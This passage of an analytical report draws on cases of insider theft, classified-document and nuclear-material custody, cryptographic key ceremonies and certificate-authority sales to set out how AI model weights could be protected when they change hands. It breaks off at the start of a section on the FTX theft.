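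Both leaked models are now far behind the frontier. Mistral lost little even at the time because it already had better models. Neither leaker seems to have wanted money, so a developer that worries only about spies and rivals may overlook a recipient who simply likes to share. The developers were almost certain to notice these leaks because the files were on public websites, but they might never have found out if a recipient had quietly sold a copy.

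### Access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 a small group of outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, without permission. No report says that they took its weights. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026) describes people using a model that was already running, though the headline could suggest that the weights leaked.

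Anthropic had limited Mythos to about 40 companies, but a group from a private online chat whose members look for unreleased models gained access on the day Anthropic announced it. One of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and they combined that person's access with a guess about where the model was located. The guess drew on details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had earlier obtained from Mercor, a company that helps train AI models. The group was still using Mythos when Bloomberg reported the story about two weeks later.

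*Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the activity went beyond the vendor's environment or affected its own systems. If that is right, Anthropic could end the intrusion by closing accounts and changing addresses, which Meta could not do once outsiders had LLaMA on their own computers.

Information leaked from one supplier, Mercor, helped people find a model through another, so a new custodian should not reuse the old custodian's server names and addresses. David Lindner, a security executive at another company, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. He also said that China must already have breached the model, but he offered no evidence.

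### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the software for its supercomputing data centres. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account, according to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). The charges concerned the design of Google's AI chips and the systems that join thousands of them together, not model weights.

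Google logged transfers out of its network, but Ding avoided immediate detection by copying material into the Notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those. This method would not work for terabytes of weights, which is one reason to be careful about applying his case to weight theft.

He began uploading about three weeks before emails from a Chinese start-up showed that it had offered him a job as chief technology officer. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company in China. He did not resign from Google until 26 December 2023, 19 months after the first upload.

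Google first caught the engineer over a later batch of files, which he uploaded from China on 2 December. When an investigator questioned him, he signed a statement saying he had permanently deleted all his copies, but he did not mention the earlier files. Trial evidence showed that he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He must therefore have downloaded them after signing the statement.

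On 29 December Google learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as his company's chief executive. It suspended his access, searched his past activity and only then discovered the year of uploads, almost eight months after they ended. Camera footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge on three days when he was in China, which made him appear to be at work.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The judge overturned the espionage convictions in August for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. The theft convictions stood. Ding's lawyer had argued that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage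 Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

The judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). A sentence of that length may not deter someone who expects to build a company on what he steals.

### xAI and its former engineer

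Xuechen Li was one of xAI's first 20 or so engineers and worked across all its technology. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that he copied confidential files to personal storage on 25 July 2025. The same day, he received the last of about $7 million from selling xAI shares. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI.

On his last day, 1 August, Li signed a certificate saying he had returned all of xAI's material. xAI says it discovered the copying ten days later, in a routine review of logs from software that monitors data leaving the company. It also says Li admitted taking the files, and deleting logs and renaming files to conceal what he had done. Later accounts of the allegations describe source code, not weights.

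Getting the files back was harder than detecting the theft. Li agreed to a search of his devices and accounts, but according to xAI he did not provide the password for the most important account. He had changed it on the day xAI confronted him and later said he could not remember it. xAI also found accounts he had not disclosed.

In September 2025 a judge ordered Li to give up his devices and accounts for up to 14 days. She also barred him from working on generative AI for any competitor until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its files. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) let him object to parts of this on the ground that he might incriminate himself. He faced a criminal investigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).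 When there is a criminal investigation, the person who knows where the copies are may have a legal reason not to reveal their location.

OpenAI withdrew its offer to Li. xAI still sued OpenAI, alleging that a second engineer had also copied code before moving there. The judge dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI itself acquired or used the secrets, or encouraged anyone to steal them. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that when the earlier order kept Li out of OpenAI, it also removed any basis for xAI to argue that OpenAI used what he took. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, the judge rejected an amended complaint in June and described OpenAI's questions to Li about his past projects as "routine".

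A developer that suspected a rival of running its stolen weights would also need evidence, but it could not inspect the rival's servers. It could instead argue that the rival was unlikely to have built the model independently, as WeRide did in an earlier case about self-driving cars. WeRide accused its former chief executive of taking source code to a competitor. Its expert testified that the competitor could not have independently built what it demonstrated ten weeks after another former employee left WeRide, and the court accepted this as evidence of copying. A company that suddenly offered a frontier model without enough chips to train one would look similarly suspicious. It could reply that it had adapted a model whose weights anyone can download. A watermark in the stolen weights would make that claim easier to check.

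### How close thefts are to a departure

Older research also links insider theft to people leaving their jobs. CERT, a security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, examined 48 cases of intellectual-property theft for *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011). In its wider work on such cases, CERT found that more than half of the thieves took at least some of the material within 30 days of leaving.

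The words "at least some" matter because an insider may also have taken files before the 30-day window. Li allegedly copied xAI's files three days before he resigned, well inside the window. Ding's December batch also fits, but his earlier uploads of more than 1,000 files do not, so Google would have missed them if it had checked only his last 30 days.

CERT also warns employers that insider risk increases during mergers, at both the acquired company and the buyer, because staff are anxious about their future. The warning is reasonable, but CERT did not include a measured rate of theft.

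All these figures come from detected cases, and employers watch departing staff more closely than others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that only a quarter of thefts happen near a departure, and companies catch 80% of those but 20% of the rest. Of 100 thefts, they would catch 20 near a departure and 15 at other times. Thefts near a departure would then make up 57% of known cases (20 ÷ 35) but only 25% of all thefts. CERT's finding could likewise come partly from where companies look.

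Careless thieves are probably overrepresented among known cases. Ding pitched his company at an investor conference, and the people who leaked LLaMA and the Mistral model put the files on public websites. Someone who copied weights during a migration, stayed in the job for two years and told nobody would be much harder to find. Companies may also settle some cases privately. The public record therefore shows how some insiders behave, but it can't be used to estimate the chance that a particular handover will lead to a theft.

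### Who could take weights during a handover

A handover gives several groups of people unusual access, and some of them also have a motive and little supervision.

| Group | Access | Possible motive | Why supervision may be weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migration engineers | They read and write complete weight files | A job offer or a new company of their own | Moving huge files is their job |
| Staff about to be laid off | Their old accounts still work, and they know where the backups are | Resentment, or hope of impressing a new employer | Their managers may be leaving too |
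| Temporary contractors | They have administrator rights for a few days or weeks | Payment from someone else, or curiosity | Each company may assume the other is checking them |
| The receiving team | It has a working copy on its own machines | Enthusiasm, or commercial advantage | The developer cannot see its systems |

Migration engineers are probably the greatest concern while the files are moving. No migration engineer is publicly known to have stolen weights, but Ding and Li both had broad access because their work required it. The SL5 draft's rule that two people must approve any operation on the weights would make theft harder. The rule works only if the second person checks, and a colleague was willing to scan Ding's badge for him.

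There is less evidence about layoffs. Ding and Li left by choice, each with another project or job waiting, so resentment at losing a job does not explain either case. An employer planning layoffs knows the date before the staff do and can withdraw access to the weights before announcing it. This is difficult if the same people must keep the old servers running for months after a sale.

Cashing out shares may also make employees more likely to leave. xAI says it helped Li sell some of his shares partly to keep him, but he resigned within days of receiving the cash. An acquisition can pay out many employees' shares at once, which removes a reason to stay just as the weights are moving. The buyer could hold back part of the payment until the handover is complete. That would keep some people in their jobs, but it wouldn't stop someone who expected to earn more from a rival.

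The Mythos incident is a reason to worry about contractors, and the Mistral leak is a reason to worry about the receiving team. The receiving team poses a risk for the longest time because it keeps a working copy after the engineers and contractors leave. Most people in all four groups will never steal anything, and heavy-handed monitoring could drive away staff the handover depends on.

Ding signed a false deletion certificate, and xAI alleges that Li did too. In both cases the employer learned the truth from logs. Google could still trace Ding's first uploads 19 months later because it had kept its logs. After a migration or merger, logs may disappear when the old servers are shut down, so the new custodian should get a copy before then.

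## Lessons from classified documents and nuclear material

Governments have long had to transfer secret or dangerous items and make sure that nobody kept any. US rules for classified documents and nuclear material cover who may receive an item, how it travels and what happens when the company holding it changes owners. Most of these practices would also work for model weights. The main exception is counting items to detect theft, because a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place.

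### A Top Secret report changes hands

Suppose a defence contractor has to send a printed Top Secret report to a subcontractor. Both companies are "cleared", meaning the government has found them eligible to hold classified information. Most of the steps for sending the report come from *Safeguarding classified information*, part of the industrial security rules in the Code of Federal Regulations.

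Before a contractor sends a Top Secret report to a subcontractor, it has to get written permission from the agency it is working for. It also has to confirm that the subcontractor needs the report and has a Top Secret clearance, and that a government security agency has approved the place where the subcontractor will store it. A developer sending model weights to a partner usually has no such agency to rely on, so it has to inspect the partner's security itself or pay someone else to do it.

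Next, an official in charge of Top Secret material records the report and its copy number. The company must also inventory all its Top Secret material every year. Neither duty applies to the lower levels, Secret and Confidential.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Transmission* requires classified material to be wrapped in two layers, both of which must hide the contents and reveal any tampering. The inner layer is marked with the classification, and the outer layer must not show it. A locked briefcase can serve as the outer layer, which fits Vox's account of the delivery to Los Alamos.

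Top Secret documents may never go by post or commercial carrier. A cleared courier can take them, keeping them in constant possession and delivering them directly. The sender checks the contents against a list before departure, and the courier carries a copy of the list. If the journey takes more than a day, the sender has to arrange approved overnight storage in advance.

When the package arrives, the subcontractor inspects it for tampering, confirms the contents and acknowledges receipt. An earlier version of the contractors' manual, reproduced in FISWG's *Shipping and Receiving*, was more specific and required the receiver to compare the contents with the enclosed receipt, promptly tell the sender about any discrepancy, and otherwise sign and return the receipt. For documents containing nuclear secrets, the receipt must identify the document, the date, the recipient and the person handing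 it over, according to the text on FindLaw.

The current rules call for "timely" acknowledgement but do not set a deadline or explicitly require the sender to follow up on a missing receipt. However, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), a contractor must start an inquiry immediately when a loss is suspected and report the loss to the government if the inquiry confirms it. A careful sender would therefore set its own deadline for the receipt and treat a receipt still missing after that as a suspected loss.

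The subcontractor needs the agency's permission to keep the report for more than two years after the contract ends, and its request must name the document. If it doesn't get permission, two authorised people destroy the report and record that they did so. The subcontractor must also report finding any document it had previously written off.

Almost all of this would work for a disk of encrypted weights. The receipt would be even more useful, because it could include the file's hash. Numbering the copies would help much less, because every move to another machine creates a new copy. The industrial security rules already make some allowance for this, since a contractor does not have to number Top Secret files individually on an approved computer system if it can show that the numbers are unnecessary. Security then depends on controlling the system and its users, and a custodian of weights would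 have to rely on the same controls.

### When someone buys a cleared contractor

When a company buys a contractor with a security clearance, the contractor may share classified information with its new parent only if the parent has a clearance at the same level or higher. By contrast, the buyer of an AI developer can usually give itself access to the weights on closing day. A developer could adopt a similar rule by agreeing with the buyer that nobody from the parent company will get access until an outside assessor has approved the parent's security.

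A contractor cleared to handle classified information must tell the government about a change of ownership, new senior managers or an approaching bankruptcy. If a potential buyer is foreign, the contractor must report the talks once they could reasonably lead to foreign control, well before anyone signs a contract. When merger negotiations begin, it must also name the investor and propose a way to limit the investor's influence. In Character.AI's bankruptcy, the court learned who was backing the opening bidder only after the company had chosen the bid.

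The government then assesses "foreign ownership, control or influence", usually shortened to FOCI. The question is whether a foreign interest could use its power over the company to reach classified information or disrupt classified work. Officials consider the foreign country's record of espionage, the company's record of obeying the law, the sensitivity of the information and any ownership by a foreign government. They can choose from several remedies:

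| Remedy | When it may be enough | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The foreign shareholder has no right to a board seat | The board certifies that the shareholder will not get access to classified information |
| Security control agreement | The shareholder has a right to a board seat but does not control the company | At least one cleared US citizen joins the board as an outside director |
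| Special security agreement | The foreign owner controls the company | The owner keeps a minority voice on the board; access to the most sensitive information usually needs a separate government finding |
| Voting trust or proxy agreement | The foreign owner controls the company | Cleared US citizens with no earlier ties to the company or its owner cast the owner's votes |

Under a proxy agreement, the foreign owner still benefits financially and may keep a veto over selling the company or filing for bankruptcy, but the proxy holders run the business independently. The company must also give the government a diagram showing which networks it shares with its owner and which it protects from them. The company and its owner generally may not share a building. If the company refuses a suitable remedy, it loses its clearance.

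A proxy board could control access to a developer's weights while a foreign owner collected the profits. This would suit a purely financial investor. A technology company that wanted the model for its own products would have much less reason to buy on those terms, so the remedy might work mainly by discouraging such companies from buying.

These rules protect classified information, but most frontier weights are ordinary trade secrets. The Department of Defense (2026) proposed in May to extend its ownership checks to many contractors without clearances. The proposal covers most awards above $5 million and would raise the annual number of cases from about 2,000 to 41,000, according to Latham & Watkins' *DoD Proposes Rule Requiring Ownership and Control Disclosures for Most Awards* (2026). In *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026),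 Covington expected a final rule later in the year. An AI developer with a large defence contract might then have to reveal its owners even if it held nothing classified.

### Accounting for nuclear material

Anyone shipping plutonium or enriched uranium must first verify that the receiver may hold that type, form and quantity of material, according to a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission guide. For some categories of material, a regulation published by FindLaw requires the shipper to check the container and its seals before departure and the receiver to check them again on arrival. A tamper-indicating seal shows that someone has opened the container, though it may not keep a thief out. The Code of Federal Regulations also requires hand-to-hand receipts for certain shipments wherever custody changes along the route.

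When nuclear material changes hands, the shipper and the receiver each measure it. Their figures rarely match exactly because every instrument has some error, so regulators set an alarm threshold to decide which differences matter. The Code of Federal Regulations defines this threshold as a quantity of material that triggers a response. For certain research operations, the Code requires an investigation if more than 200 grams of plutonium are unaccounted for and the difference exceeds three times its standard error, a measure of how much a result typically varies by chance.

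The NRC's guide calls for comparing the two sides' figures by container, by shipment and cumulatively. A worked example with invented figures shows why the cumulative comparison is useful. Suppose the shipper's measurement has a standard error of 3 grams and the receiver's has one of 4 grams. The standard error of the difference is:

√(3² + 4²) = 5 grams.

If the standard error for each shipment is 5 grams and the threshold for an investigation is three standard errors, or 15 grams, a shipment that arrives 12 grams short would not trigger one. But ten such shipments in a row would be 120 grams short in total. The standard error of that total is √10 × 5, or about 16 grams, so the threshold would be about 47 grams. The total shortfall is well above that, so either someone is stealing a little each time or one of the instruments is faulty.

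Weights are much easier to measure than plutonium. If the sender's and receiver's hashes match, the files are identical, with no measurement error to allow for. But matching hashes don't rule out theft, because copying weights, unlike stealing plutonium, leaves the original intact.

A custodian could instead count the data leaving its network. If it had approved a single two-terabyte transfer and the meter at the network's edge recorded four terabytes, it would have good reason to investigate. Small differences would be normal because computers resend lost data and add addressing information, so the custodian would need a threshold here too. The meter would not record a copy carried out on a disk.

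Nuclear organisations also use two-person control. Under the US military's version, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and each of the two people must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. An AI company could easily neglect the second condition, for example by having a manager approve an engineer's script for moving the weights when the manager can't read the script.

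### The flight from Minot to Barksdale

In August 2007 the US Air Force unknowingly flew six nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. It had been moving cruise missiles to Barksdale after removing their warheads. A B-52 bomber was due to carry 12 missiles on two racks, but staff had not properly prepared six of the missiles, according to Randolph's *Air Force releases B-52 munitions transfer investigation results*.

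The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), an inquiry by a Pentagon advisory panel, found that the error began when staff at Minot replaced one of the pylons scheduled to be moved with another whose parts were closer to expiring. They updated the movement plan but not the documents that crews used for their daily work, so the crews collected the original pylon, which still had its warheads.

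Four groups should have caught the mistake before take-off:

| Group | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Crew opening the storage building | It did not properly check the missiles, a job that should take about 45 minutes |
| Convoy crew | It began hitching up the trailer during the first check and did not verify the payloads |
| Aircraft's crew chief | The chief accepted the missiles without the required check |
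| Flight crew | An officer inspected only the pylon without warheads |

The detail about the flight crew comes from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, which also reports that the warheads sat unnoticed at Barksdale for nine hours after landing, until a convoy crew following the proper procedure found them. By then, more than 36 hours had passed without anyone noticing they were missing, according to the committee chairman's opening statement in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008). At the same hearing, an Air Force general testified that the weapons had always been in the hands of American airmen, but conceded that the pilots had not known what they were carrying and that Minot had not posted the extra guards that nuclear weapons require.

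About 25 people had failed to do something they were supposed to do, including a deputy maintenance chief at Minot who noticed the pylon was the wrong one and did not tell his supervisor.

Crews used to sign a form listing each weapon's serial number whenever custody changed. The Air Force dropped this for bomber weapons, which normally moved only around the base for exercises, but kept it for the warheads of land-based missiles. Crews had also become casual about marking the missiles without warheads. They used to put placards on several sides of a pylon and orange cones around it, but by 2007 they considered a single sheet of paper enough. Inspectors had not noticed the decline, partly because some inspections required a unit to prepare only one aircraft. The Defense Science Board recommended restoring the signed forms and storing nuclear weapons separately from everything else.

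If four checks each missed one error in ten, and the misses were independent, all four would miss the same error only once in 10,000 times (0.1⁴). The misses at Minot were not independent, because the crews all expected missiles without warheads and had picked up the same bad habits. An AI company could have the same problem if four engineers on one team approved a transfer, each assuming that another had looked at it carefully.

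Model weights are easier to identify than nuclear missiles. A missile with a warhead looks the same from outside as one without, so a crew has to inspect it closely. A hash would immediately distinguish an approved model from, for example, an experimental version without safety training. A receiving computer could refuse any file whose hash was not on a list signed by both parties. If the plan changed, both parties would have to sign a new list, so engineers could not keep working from the old one.

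### Documents left at Mar-a-Lago

Donald Trump left office in January 2021, and the National Archives began asking for missing records that May. In January 2022 it received 15 boxes, which contained 197 documents with classification markings, according to the federal indictment against him. A subpoena produced another 38 that June, and one of his lawyers certified that a diligent search had been made. In August FBI agents searched Mar-a-Lago, his Florida home, and found 102 more.

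The search recovered about 30% of the 337 documents, more than 18 months after Trump left office. Prosecutors alleged that an aide had moved boxes, on Trump's instructions, before the lawyer looked through them. Trump pleaded not guilty. A judge dismissed the case before trial, in July 2024, on the ground that the special counsel's appointment was unlawful.

A company that wants its weights back could face a difficulty like the one the National Archives had in recovering documents from a former president, although a contractor, unlike a former president, can lose its clearance. The Archives apparently had no complete list of what had left the White House, so it could not tell when it had everything. It also relied on the former president's own side to search for documents until the FBI obtained a warrant. A developer can't send in the FBI whenever it doubts a partner's deletion certificate,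 but it can put a right to inspect the partner's systems into the contract, which is easiest before the partner has the weights. Even a thorough inspection would cover only the machines that the inspectors knew about.

### Why companies follow security rules

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, RAND, 2025) compares how the United States enforces security rules in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals, health care and classified contracting, and draws on interviews with experts from government, cybersecurity and the AI industry. It finds that the rules worked best when someone independent checked compliance, companies had something to lose, and the supervisor had enough staff and legal power.

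The case for independent checks is strong. The Pentagon at first let contractors certify their own cybersecurity. When auditors examined a sample in 2019, they found missing multi-factor authentication and poor protection of sensitive information, and the Pentagon now requires outside assessments for many contractors. Health regulators had a similar experience with hospitals and insurers that assessed themselves. A developer should therefore be wary of a partner that only fills in a questionnaire before receiving weights. Inspections can also fail, as they did at Minot, so an assessor should watch a rehearsal of the whole transfer, using a harmless file of the same size, instead of just reading the procedure.

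Nuclear plant operators can lose their licences, and contractors can lose the right to do classified work. Mitch and colleagues found that regulators seldom use such penalties and usually give companies time to fix problems. The threat still matters to a company that depends on the work, but an AI developer that earns most of its money from businesses and consumers could give up its classified contracts if the rules became too burdensome.

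Supervisors also run short of resources. The health department's investigative staff fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, and at one point numbered only 60, while breaches and complaints increased. Because FedRAMP was slow to approve cloud services, some agencies used services it had not approved. The Pentagon could have similar problems if its ownership cases increase twentyfold.

Mitch and colleagues could not determine which approach produced the best security, because companies release little data about their security. They also spoke to relatively few current employees of AI companies. But they point out that individual attention is more practical with so few frontier developers. A small team of inspectors could visit every one, whereas the health rules cover more than a million organisations, far too many to visit.

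## Lessons from cryptographic keys

Cryptographic keys are the closest comparison for model weights, because a thief can copy either without removing the original. Armed forces, internet bodies and cryptocurrency exchanges have all had to pass keys to new custodians, and some of their failures are well documented.

### How the US military moves its keys

The US military uses the term communications security, or COMSEC, for the protection of its messages. Its cryptographic keys may be printed lists, paper tapes or electronic files. Each unit that holds keys has a COMSEC account, in which it records the items it receives, passes on and destroys.

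One formally appointed person is responsible for a COMSEC account. A defence checklist reproduced in STIG Viewer's *COMSEC Account Management* (2025) warns that without this appointment the unit could mismanage or lose its keys, and that without vetting the job could go to someone who should not have access. Inspectors also ask for written procedures and past inspection reports, according to STIG Viewer's *COMSEC Account Management* (2026).

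When a key moves to another account, the custodian records it in a transfer report, and the receiving custodian acknowledges delivery, much as with classified documents. Custodians take regular inventories, in some places at every shift change. When a custodian leaves, the old and new custodians count the contents of the account together.

The most sensitive keys require "two-person integrity", the military's name for two-person control. Two authorised people must be present whenever anyone handles the key, and its container must be secured so that nobody, including the custodian, can open it alone. The U.S. Army in Europe divided the check sheet on each of these containers into a red side and a blue side, and each of the two teams initialled its own side.

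Two cleared people must witness the destruction of a key and complete the report immediately afterwards. Units also plan for emergencies. If local unrest looks likely to be brief, for instance, a unit might destroy only its more sensitive out-of-date keys and move or lock up the rest. The U.S. Navy's *EKMS-1B*, an earlier manual, warns that breaking the rules could lead to prosecution under the espionage laws.

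A serious weakness of the accounts is that they do not detect copying. The Navy learned this from the case of John Walker, a communications specialist who sold key lists to the Soviet Union from the late 1960s and ran a spy ring until his arrest in 1985. He photographed the lists and put them back, so an inventory would have found them all present. One member of his ring, Jerry Whitworth, was for a time the custodian of his ship's cryptographic keys.

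An AI company could easily adopt the joint count when one custodian replaces another, and the count would help it find forgotten backups. But Walker's case suggests that the company should put more effort into never leaving anyone alone with readable weights.

### The ceremony for the internet's root key

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Its top-level directory, the root zone, carries digital signatures that let computers detect forged entries. These signatures depend on a single key. PTI manages the root zone, according to its *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025). PTI is an affiliate of ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names.

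PTI keeps the root key in hardware security modules at two guarded sites, in California and Virginia. It uses the key about four times a year, at a ceremony that follows a published script:

1. Staff take a module out of one safe. The credentials that activate it are in safe-deposit boxes inside another.
2. Volunteers from outside the organisation, called Crypto Officers, each bring a key to one of the boxes, according to *Trusted Community Representative Roles*.
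3. At least three of the seven officers have to take part before the module will work. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the seven to come from separate organisations with no ties to PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone.
4. The module signs the working keys that Verisign will use over the next quarter.
5. Staff seal the equipment in numbered tamper-evident bags and return it to the safes.

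Anyone can watch the ceremony online. IANA, the registry that PTI runs, also publishes the scripts, audit logs and photographs, according to its page *DNSSEC Information*. Outside auditors report on the controls.

PTI moves the key to another module only in encrypted form. In October 2016, for example, staff generated a new root key in Virginia and installed a copy in California the following February. Disposal of old modules also has to be planned. The ceremony scheduled for 12 August 2026 included destroying two of them as well as the usual signing.

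These precautions can make the key harder for PTI itself to reach. In February 2020 a jammed safe delayed the ceremony for several days while a locksmith drilled it open. The delay did no harm because PTI signs well in advance. A company whose customers were waiting for a model to come back online would have much less time.

The ceremony suits a tiny key that PTI rarely uses. A model runs all day, so a company can't gather three outsiders each time the model answers a question. The company could gather them for rare events, such as installing the model at a new site or destroying the last copy at an old one.

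### How any three of seven can act

PTI's modules enforce the three-officer rule, so the officers never hold pieces of the root key itself. Splitting a secret mathematically has the same effect. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. It works because three points determine a curve of the form a + bx + cx², but two do not.

Suppose the secret is 5. To keep the numbers small, the arithmetic uses only 0 to 10 and starts again at 0 after 10, so 11 counts as 0 and 16 counts as 5. The person splitting the secret picks two random numbers, here 3 and 2, and writes:

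f(x) = 5 + 3x + 2x²

Holder 1 receives f(1), which is 10. Holder 2 receives f(2), which is 19 and therefore counts as 8. The seven shares are:

| Holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 10 | 8 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 3 |

The formula and the original secret can now be destroyed. Holders 1, 2 and 3 recover the secret by taking three times the first share, subtracting three times the second and adding the third:

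(3 × 10) − (3 × 8) + 10 = 16, which counts as 5.

The same sum works for holders 2, 4 and 6, because their numbers are also evenly spaced from zero:

(3 × 8) − (3 × 5) + 7 = 16, which again counts as 5.

Other groups of three use different multipliers and get the same answer.

Together, holders 1 and 2 can work out only that the secret is 6 plus holder 3's share. That share could be any number from 0 to 10, so the secret could be too, and they have learned nothing about it. A real key is dozens of digits long, which makes guessing infeasible.

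Splitting a secret protects it against both theft and loss. If each holder had a 2% chance of losing a share to a thief (an invented figure), thieves would have about a 0.026% chance of getting at least three of the seven. If each holder had a 10% chance of being unreachable on a given day, the chance that fewer than three could be reached would be about 0.018%. Both results depend on the holders being independent. Seven employees of one company might all obey the same dishonest manager, which is a good reason for IANA's rule about separate organisations.

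Shamir's method is vulnerable when three holders combine their shares, because the whole secret then appears on one machine, and whoever controls that machine could copy it. A module that checks for three credentials and keeps the key inside avoids this problem, as long as the module is secure.

### WoSign's secret purchase of StartCom

A certificate authority is an organisation that vouches for the identity of websites by signing certificates with its private key. Browser makers keep a list of the authorities they trust, called a root store. Anyone with an authority's key could make a convincing certificate for a fake bank website, so it matters a great deal who controls the key.

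On 1 November 2015 the Chinese certificate authority WoSign took full ownership of StartCom, an Israeli one, through companies in Britain and Hong Kong. The purchase was legal, but Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, required authorities to report any change of ownership, and neither company did. In February 2016 the companies' representatives denied that there was anything to report, and StartCom made legal threats against a former employee who tried to publicise the purchase. *WoSign's Ownership of StartCom* (Markham, 2016) later traced the purchase through public company registers.

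The certificates also revealed the link between the companies. In December 2015 StartCom closed its website for four days for an upgrade. Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom* reports that StartCom's certificates afterwards had serial numbers with the same odd pattern as WoSign's. StartCom's quiet days for issuing certificates also shifted from Friday and Saturday, the Israeli weekend, to Saturday and Sunday. Mozilla concluded that StartCom was now using WoSign's systems or a copy of them.

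In the same investigation, Mozilla found that WoSign had backdated certificates to evade a ban on an outdated signing method. In October 2016 Mozilla decided to reject certificates that the two companies issued after 21 October, citing their "levels of deception" (*Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates*, Mozilla, 2016). Google made the same decision. *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (Whalley, 2016) states that WoSign had replaced StartCom's infrastructure, staff and policies with its own. The hidden sale was only part of the case against the companies, so it is hard to know whether browser makers would have acted as firmly over the sale alone.

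Outsiders could catch WoSign because the certificates an authority issues are public, so researchers can collect millions of them and look for patterns. A company that secretly ran a copy of someone else's model on its own servers would publish nothing comparable, so a developer can't count on outsiders to notice an undeclared change of custody.

### Symantec's sale to DigiCert

Symantec openly sold a troubled certificate business. In March 2017, Google warned that it would stop trusting Symantec's certificates unless the company took certain protective measures. After months of dispute, Symantec agreed to sell the business to a competitor, DigiCert, for $950 million, according to eWeek's *Symantec Selling SSL Certificate Business to DigiCert for $950M*. The sale closed on 31 October 2017, the companies announced in *DigiCert Completes Acquisition of Symantec’s Website Security and Related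 PKI Solutions* (2017).

A new owner did not restore browser makers' trust in the old keys. DigiCert (2017) told customers that Google required Symantec's roots to stop issuing website certificates by 1 December, when DigiCert's own systems would take over. Chrome phased out its trust in the old certificates over the following year. DigiCert replaced all of Symantec's infrastructure and more than five million certificates, according to Help Net Security's *DigiCert works with its partners to move past Google’s distrust of Symantec*.

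DigiCert bought customers and staff without having to rely on keys whose history it could not fully check. The buyer of an AI developer can also replace the servers, passwords and encryption keys, but not the weights, because they are what it paid for.

### What browser makers now require

The three main root programmes all ask for advance notice of a sale. Microsoft's *Program Requirements* asks for 120 days' notice before a certificate authority transfers ownership of a root. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires 30 days' notice and allows Google to make the authority apply again from the beginning. Mozilla requires advance notice but does not specify how many days. Google and Mozilla tell authorities not to assume that trust is transferable.

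Mozilla's rules are the most detailed, and a new version took effect on 1 July 2026. Wilson (2026) explained in *MRSP 3.1*, when proposing the new version, that it covers transfers of key custody as well as sales of companies. Mozilla considers whether the buyer has run a trusted authority before, and whether the existing staff, systems and audits will continue. If the deal brings new or greater risk, there must be a public discussion about whether to keep trusting the authority. Buying a company and leaving its operations alone does not by itself count as a greater risk.

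Stricter rules apply when the equipment that holds the key moves to another site after a sale. Mozilla requires the companies to write a transfer plan, have auditors review it, and stop issuing certificates before the move begins. Auditors check the old site, then watch the exchange of the equipment or the encrypted key while a camera records it. Another audit confirms that the key has arrived safely. When a root changes operators, the old operator remains responsible for the private key until Mozilla has an auditor's statement that the transfer succeeded.

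Keeping the seller responsible until an outsider confirms the result would be useful for weights too, because it gives both companies a reason to complete the transfer. Stopping all use during the transfer would be harder to copy, because few AI companies would agree to switch off a popular model for days.

Certificate authorities can still pass on trust by accident. In August 2026 Google told SECOM, a Japanese authority, that a certificate SECOM had issued had brought authorities run by another organisation into Chrome's root store without permission. SECOM had not realised that the notification rule applied to this arrangement, according to its report on Bugzilla, Mozilla's public bug tracker.

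Browser makers can enforce such rules because they can make a key almost worthless by removing it from their lists of trusted keys. Nobody has similar power over a company that holds a usable copy of a model.

### The theft at FTX

FTX was a large cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. Its customers' assets were in digital wallets. Whoever has the private key to a wallet can send its contents anywhere, and the owner can't reverse the transfer.

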